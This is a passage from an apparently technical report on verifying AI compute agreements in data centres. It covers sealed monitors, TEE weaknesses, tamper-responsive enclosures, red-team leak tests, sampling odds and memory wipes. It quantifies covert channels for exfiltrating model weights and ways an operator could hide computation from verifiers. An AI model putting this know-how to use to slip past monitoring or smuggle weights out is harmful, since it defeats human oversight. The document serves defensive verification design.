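A sealed unit could hold the power sensor and the signature check, and report to the verifier only whether the work appeared to match what the operator declared. The more often it reports, the more information it could leak if someone tampered with it. One yes-or-no verdict every five seconds is 0.2 bits per second, so a tampered unit could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 21 minutes. With a separate unit on each of 100,000 chips, the total would be 20 kilobits per second. With a single daily verdict for the whole building, sending the same key would take 256 days.

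The gateway's mutual checking could also work here. If the operator's own processor received the same readings and ran the same test, it could compare the results before a verdict left the building. The operator would then notice a unit that was encoding secrets, and the verifier would not have to rely on the operator's processor.

A verifier that sees only the unit's verdicts, and not the underlying signal, can't investigate them. An alarm could mean hidden training, a faulty sensor or a new customer with unusual requests. A steady "all clear" could also be wrong, because an error in the reference recordings can let hidden training pass undetected. The verifier might notice the problem if it could see the scores. Without them, it has to test the unit regularly with known training.

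### The precedent of nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem when they considered how to confirm that an object was a warhead. Its radiation can show that it contains plutonium, but a detailed recording would also reveal the weapon's design. Their solution was the information barrier, a sealed box with the detector and a computer inside that displays only a result, typically as a green or red light.

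From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system. It was meant to show inspectors whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum, without revealing the exact mass or composition. The three parties never put it into regular use.

The hardest part was getting both sides to trust the box. The host had to be sure that it did not store or transmit secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that a green light reflected a real measurement. Each side wanted to examine the box in private, which would also give it a chance to alter the electronics. The host could not let the inspectors take the box home once it had measured a real warhead. Cankaya quotes a review of the field that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

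A partial remedy is to build many identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. This would suit a large data centre, which might need hundreds of power sensors. The inspectors could still miss very subtle changes, such as sabotage in the chemical treatment of the silicon.

The AI problem is harder than warhead verification in several ways. A warhead stays the same for years, so inspectors can agree on a test once and apply it briefly. Models and software change every few weeks, so the test has to be updated, and each update gives both sides a new reason for suspicion. An operator can also disguise the power signal of its chips, whereas a warhead's owner can't change the radiation that plutonium emits.

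Permitted and forbidden AI work also use the same equipment. *War on the Rocks* cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo has one purpose and is easy to see from outside, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. AI data centres fall between the two because they are large and visible from outside but have mixed uses.

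The political basis may differ too. Some nuclear agreements worked because each side accepted that the other could retaliate, but a state that expects a lasting advantage from winning an AI race has less reason to accept monitoring.

Verification is in one respect easier for AI than for warheads. An operator can commit to a computation with a hash, and a separate machine can repeat it exactly, which is impossible with a warhead. The verifier therefore doesn't have to rely entirely on one measurement by one sealed box.

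### How secure trusted execution environments are

A trusted execution environment, a feature many chips already have, could replace the sealed box. The chip encrypts the environment's memory and signs a report, called an attestation, of which software it loaded. The verifier could inspect the monitoring software once and then check that the chips had loaded it, without seeing prompts or weights. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use this technology to process private AI requests, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026).

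Chipmakers designed these environments mainly to resist hostile software, not an opponent who can open the machine. Gloria Z considers physically extracting the keys relatively easy for a state. An operator could use a stolen key to sign false reports from its own data centre, and a verifier that controls a replay facility could use one to read the operator's weights. Neither side should therefore have unsupervised access to the replay machines.

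Researchers have also broken the protection with software alone. Chipmakers can fix many of these flaws, though some fixes would slow the chip. A verifier could use performance counters to compare declared work with actual use, but earlier attacks used these counters to extract secrets from a protected area.

The attack on the GH200 shows that newer data-centre hardware has similar weaknesses. Several users can share a chip by running in separate partitions. These are not trusted execution environments, but they are also supposed to isolate users. The attack leaked information between partitions through a hardware counter that they all share. If a verifier's monitoring program ran in one partition, it might be able to learn about the operator's work in another. The researchers reported the flaw to Nvidia.

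Even if nobody has broken into a trusted execution environment, its signed report doesn't prove everything a verifier needs to know. The report may leave out settings that change how the software behaves, a weakness that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised in its audit of WhatsApp's system. The chipmaker, or anyone who obtains its signing keys, could also produce valid reports for software that never ran. A government is unlikely to accept that risk if all the suppliers are in a rival country.

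The operator could also run a second, unmonitored virtual machine alongside the approved one. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days without appearing in any report. The verifier would still need evidence from power meters, network taps or replay to account for those chips.

As of June 2026, Gloria Z judges current environments too vulnerable for an international treaty, but thinks most flaws can be fixed. Dependence on the chipmakers' keys is harder to remove. Several projects now publish security chip designs so that outsiders can inspect them, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, use such chips. Outsiders still can't easily check whether a factory followed the published design.

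### Sealed processors beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposed design of the kind Ansari describes, with a guarantee processor and the AI chip in a protective enclosure. In *Part II* of a series on the idea, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose publishing the processor's design and having the processor report whether the work followed agreed rules, without revealing the model.

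A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors see that somebody has opened it, which Petrie and Aarne consider sufficient for verification. A tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the AI chip when somebody breaks in. An agreement would need a tamper-responsive enclosure to restrict future use, because an operator that no longer cared about detection could open a tamper-evident one and keep using the chip.

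In the most robust version, all data going to and from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so the verifier would not have to trust the AI chip. But the processor would have access to far more secrets than a power sensor, so a hidden backdoor would do more damage. The proposal relies on independent inspection of the design to rule out backdoors. It also requires several parties to approve any change to the rules, so the verifier could not quietly turn a compliance check into surveillance.

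Tamper protection is still an open research problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. It lists resistance to well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and the privacy of chip owners among the challenges that need further work.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimate that if the processor is built into the AI chip, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a chipmaker starts work until the new chips displace older ones in advanced AI development. A chipmaker that started when they published in April 2025 would reach that point between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding the processor to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could more easily separate it from the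 chip it is meant to monitor.

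## Testing the installation and stating what it proves

Chips with built-in monitors are years away, so a near-term agreement would depend on equipment added to existing data centres. Researchers have calculated leak rates for such equipment, but nobody has yet measured most of them. The verifier therefore has to test each installation and claim only what the results support.

### Six tests in order

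1. Measure how much each enclosure and filter lets through. MIRI suggests that an inspector turn on a noise transmitter inside the enclosure and measure the leakage outside. The racks should be running, with every cable and pipe connected, because most of the leakage comes through the openings.
2. Send known test signals through the air, the floor, the coolant and the power cables at unannounced times, and record the weakest signal that the verifier's sensors detect.
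3. Inspect the hardware, opening or dismantling a random selection.
4. Challenge stored records and replay them.
5. Ask an independent red team, meaning specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to get a known file out of the building unnoticed. They should have everything a cheating operator would have, including control of the chips' software.
6. Repeat the relevant tests whenever maintenance opens an enclosure, moves a cable or replaces a server.

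The first two tests provide the numbers needed to calculate a channel's capacity. Suppose the walls weaken radio signals by 30 dB, and the sensors detect anything stronger than 32 dB below the noise. An undetected signal would then be at least 62 dB below the noise when it reached a receiver outside, which limits a 1 GHz band to about 0.9 kb/s. As before, this limit holds only if there are noise transmitters outside the walls too.

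The installation would need routine retesting. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training, a unit of 576 chips would have an unexpected failure about every three and a half days. Even if few of these failures need a technician, repairs would soon change the enclosure the inspectors tested. Cankaya proposes that guards or cameras record everyone who enters and every device they touch, so the verifier would know what to retest. MIRI also suggests setting each filter's electronics in clear resin with reflective particles and having the auditor record the particles' pattern. A change in the pattern would reveal later tampering, but this method wouldn't detect a fault built in at the factory.

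Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans for a red-team exercise on two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute. The institute will write the attack plan without showing it to Lucid, which is building the system, and both have committed to publishing negative results. The pass criteria include estimating computation from power draw to within 10% and detecting network traffic above an approved threshold. The targets include side channels, but none of the pass criteria is a leak rate in bits per second, so passing would not give a verifier the leak rates it needs. The project has no results yet. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that the system is not ready for a treaty.

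### What a random sample can rule out

The sampling formula for false records also applies to hardware. If a fraction $p$ of the items is flawed, the probability of finding at least one flaw in a random sample of $n$ is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

This formula assumes that inspectors always recognise the flaw. If they recognise it only a fraction $d$ of the time, $pd$ replaces $p$. The last column of the table shows the result for $d = 0.5$.

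| Check | Sample | Flawed share | Chance of finding a flaw | If inspectors recognise half the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying records | 3,200 | 0.1% | 96% | 80% |
| Dismantling racks | 10 | 10% | 65% | 40% |
| Dismantling racks | 300 | 1% | 95% | 78% |

If inspectors recognise the flaw in only half of the affected units they tear down ($d = 0.5$), they would need about 600 teardowns instead of 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a flaw present in 1% of units. If they can't recognise the flaw at all, they won't find it however many units they tear down.

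For replay, the verifier can estimate $d$ by planting false records and counting how many the replay flags. Estimating $d$ is harder for hardware inspection. Opening a server should reveal something as obvious as an undeclared hard drive. X-raying a part can reveal differences from a known good one, and electronics companies already use this method to find counterfeits. Destructive teardown is the most thorough method, but MIRI is unsure whether it favours the inspector or the attacker, and has only an intuition that a capable intelligence agency would know what to look for.

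A red team could provide better evidence by hiding devices in some racks before an inspection. The test would have to be large, because even if inspectors found every device in a test of 20, the verifier could be 95% confident only that inspectors find at least 86% of such devices.

Teardowns are also expensive. Dismantling 300 racks at $4 million each could destroy $1.2 billion of equipment. MIRI suggests concentrating teardowns on components that are cheap to replace and would make good hiding places.

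A sample is also unlikely to include a single bad item. The 100,000-chip building has about 1,392 racks, and an operator may need only one hidden transmitter. Ten random teardowns would have a 0.7% chance of including the right rack, and even 300 would have only a 22% chance. Teardowns are therefore useful against widespread modifications. To limit what a single device can send, the verifier has to test the enclosure and sensors of every unit.

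### Whether the risk of discovery deters cheating

MIRI and Cankaya both assume a covert adversary. In Cankaya's version of the argument, cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. The operator has to get past every layer of defence on every attempt, and one discovery could end the scheme. The verifier can therefore combine many imperfect checks.

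The argument is strong against cheating that requires many acts. An operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records has about a 4% chance of going undetected through one day of 3,200 challenges, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance over a week. The argument is much weaker against a single lasting act. If ten teardowns are the only check on a transmitter hidden in one of 1,392 racks, the operator's loss from being caught would have to be about 140 times what it hoped to gain for the teardowns to deter it.

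Cankaya points out that operators could also build a copy of the verification system, test attacks on it in secret and use only the reliable ones. He still thinks this is difficult, because an attack has to defeat all the layers at once. But the real chance of detection may be lower than the verifier estimates from its own tests.

False alarms make it hard to treat a single failed challenge as proof of cheating. Cankaya would count it as an outright failure if the operator can't produce data that matches a challenged hash. But if a replay gives a different answer, the operator may have made a false declaration, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Suppose technical faults spoil one honest replay in 100,000. At 3,200 challenges a day, there would be about 12 false alarms a year. Treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but excusing them all would let a cheating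 operator blame technical faults. Cankaya proposes testing the system in advance to learn its normal faults, and agreeing on an investigation that always ends with a finding of either error or malice, though he leaves the design of that investigation open.

Even a verifier that is certain an operator cheated may not be able to convince anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* explains that in the basic model of covert adversaries, a party that detects cheating cannot prove it to a third party, such as a judge. It proposes a certificate that the honest party can publish. Signed hashes could play a similar role when the operator's stored data doesn't match them. They would not help with an alarm from a radio or power sensor, because the operator could accuse the verifier of faking the reading.

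The most serious weakness in the deterrence argument is that an operator may be willing to be caught late. If a hidden transmitter sends out a model's weights in two days and inspectors find it three months later, they are too late to protect the weights. A government that expects a lasting advantage from the weights, or already plans to leave the agreement, may accept being caught. The argument is therefore a good reason to sample records instead of replaying all of them, but not to leave a fast channel untested.

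### A worked example

This example uses a small data centre with one of MIRI's eight-rack units. Its 576 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second, about 1.15 million in total, and answers average 1,000 tokens. The verifier has installed a gateway and an enclosure, and wants to make a statement about the past 90 days. The test results below are invented, and the limits follow from the formulas already used for each channel.

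| Channel | Test result or agreed rule | Limit, b/s |
|---|---|---|
| Packet headers and extra light in fibres | Gateway overwrites headers and sends fresh light | 0 |
| Choice of tokens | Every replayed token matches, with jointly chosen seeds | 0 |
| False records | 288,000 challenges without a failure | 200 |
| Opening and closing of connections | 100 per second, with ten possible time windows for each | 330 |
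| Interrupted answers | At most one in 10,000 | 3 |
| Temperature reports | One free digit per chip per minute | 30 |
| Radio | 1 GHz band, signal 62 dB below the noise | 910 |
| Sound in air | 345 kHz band, 40 dB below | 50 |
| Vibration through mounts and pipes | 5 MHz band, 50 dB below | 70 |
| Power cables | 64 cables, 10 kHz each, 30 dB below | 920 |
| Electrical signals in coolant | 100 kHz band, 30 dB below | 140 |
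| Magnetic fields and heat | Measured at the enclosure | 310 |
| **Total** | | **about 3,000** |

The operator could use all the channels at once, so the verifier has to add them.

The limit for false records comes from sampling. If 288,000 challenges produce no failure, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.001% of the records were false. A false record could contain anything, at about 17 bits per token, so this fraction of the unit's output could carry about 200 b/s. After one day of challenges the limit would be 18 kb/s, so the verifier couldn't sign the statement on the first day. The daily replay takes little compute, since 3,200 answers contain as many tokens as the unit produces in three seconds.

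Three unexplained replay failures during the 90 days would raise this limit to about 530 b/s. If the verifier had to accept near ties between tokens, the choice of tokens alone could carry about 115 kb/s, which would be most of the total.

The verifier also needs more confidence in each limit than in the total. If ten limits each hold with 95% confidence and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. To be 95% confident in the total, the verifier would need about 99.5% confidence in each limit.

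The next table compares the total with the tolerated rate for each claim. The model is the 70-billion-parameter one used before.

| Claim about the 90 days | Tolerated rate | Does a total of 3 kb/s support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The unit did not help chips elsewhere to train a large model, even with methods that communicate rarely | 180 kb/s | Yes |
| The model's weights did not leave uncompressed | 72 kb/s | Yes |
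| The weights did not leave compressed to 1.15 bits each | 10 kb/s | Yes |
| No hidden 1,000-token answer left | 0.002 b/s | No |
| The chips did no hidden work | No leak limit is enough | No |

The uploads for a run like Covenant-72B would take ten years at the first rate. At 3 kb/s, uploading just one of its compressed updates would take about two months.

The claims about weights hold only for a limited time, because an operator can leak the weights gradually. At 3 kb/s, it could send the whole compressed model in about ten months. The verifier could therefore repeat the claim for the second and third 90-day periods, but not for a full year.

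On this evidence, the verifier could sign the following statement:

> During these 90 days, the tested routes out of this unit could together carry at most about 3 kb/s. An independent red team with full control of the chips did not exceed this rate. At this rate, the unit could not have contributed usefully to training a 70-billion-parameter model elsewhere, and the weights of such a model could not have left the unit, even compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. These conclusions assume that the list of routes is complete and that nobody had unrecorded access to the unit. The unit could still have run hidden computations or exported short results.

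The statement applies to one unit. From a building with 174 such units, the compressed weights could leave in less than two days.

### If one channel is untested

Suppose the verifier has installed the power filters but has not tested the noise meant to hide signals below 10 kHz. The filters alone leave between 640 kb/s and 4.3 Mb/s, so the verifier can't enter zero for the power cables. It can't enter 920 b/s either, because that number depends on the noise.

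At those rates, the compressed weights could leave in five hours to a day and a half, so the verifier has to remove both claims about weights from the statement. The training claim also becomes much weaker, because the uploads for a run like Covenant-72B would take five months to three years instead of more than ten years. The verifier could still rule out conventional synchronous training, because even at 4.3 Mb/s one full exchange of gradients would take three days, and a run needs many thousands of them.

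Better measurements of the other channels would not help, since together they contribute only about 2 kb/s. The verifier should therefore test the channels with the highest possible capacity first.

### Memory wipes

Memory wipes, which MIRI proposes against smuggled models, require the operator to overwrite everything its machines hold. They also keep the operator from storing the results of hidden work until the agreement ends, which no leak limit can do.

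Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to check the wipe without trusting the operator's machine:

1. The verifier sends a short random seed, which the machine expands into enough data to fill its memory.
2. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply.
3. A machine that had kept other data there would have to recompute the missing value, which takes too long because each value is a hash of earlier ones. The processor in the tests can compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, and the design makes every challenged value require at least 65,536.

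Amodo Design estimates from tests on a server with H200 chips that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks, but could take over 24 hours with them. The test disk had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 over a full wipe. A weekly wipe would take up about 0.4% of the operator's computing time without the disks and 14% with them. Amodo Design plans to test whether writing to several disks at once would shorten the wipe.

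The machines also have to be wiped together, or the operator could move hidden data from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it. It expects less than 1 GiB to remain after the wipe. If 1 GiB remained on every tray, ten trays could together hold the 70-billion-parameter model at 1.15 bits per weight. The wipe would miss an undeclared hard drive, so it depends on the hardware inspections to find one.

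### Taps between servers

Taps inside the building can detect hidden work while it is running, such as a server loading an undeclared model or a large training run exchanging gradients. They have a blind spot inside copper-connected racks, and Cankaya notes that storage taps also can't reveal extra use of a model the operator has declared.

If three checks each had a 50% chance of catching an operator and failed independently, together they would have an 87.5% chance. Adding checks helps much less when one plan can evade them all. Suppose the operator uses an approved model, already loaded in a single rack, to answer requests hidden in customers' prompts. No new model crosses the storage links, and no traffic crosses the links between racks. The operator can openly reload anything a memory wipe removes, and the short answers fit within 3 kb/s.

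Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a prohibited purpose the hardest kind of violation to detect. The verifier would have to compare the declared work with the rack's power use and total capacity. Even with a re-run and favourable assumptions, the A100 tests could not rule out hidden work using about 6% of the chip's capacity.
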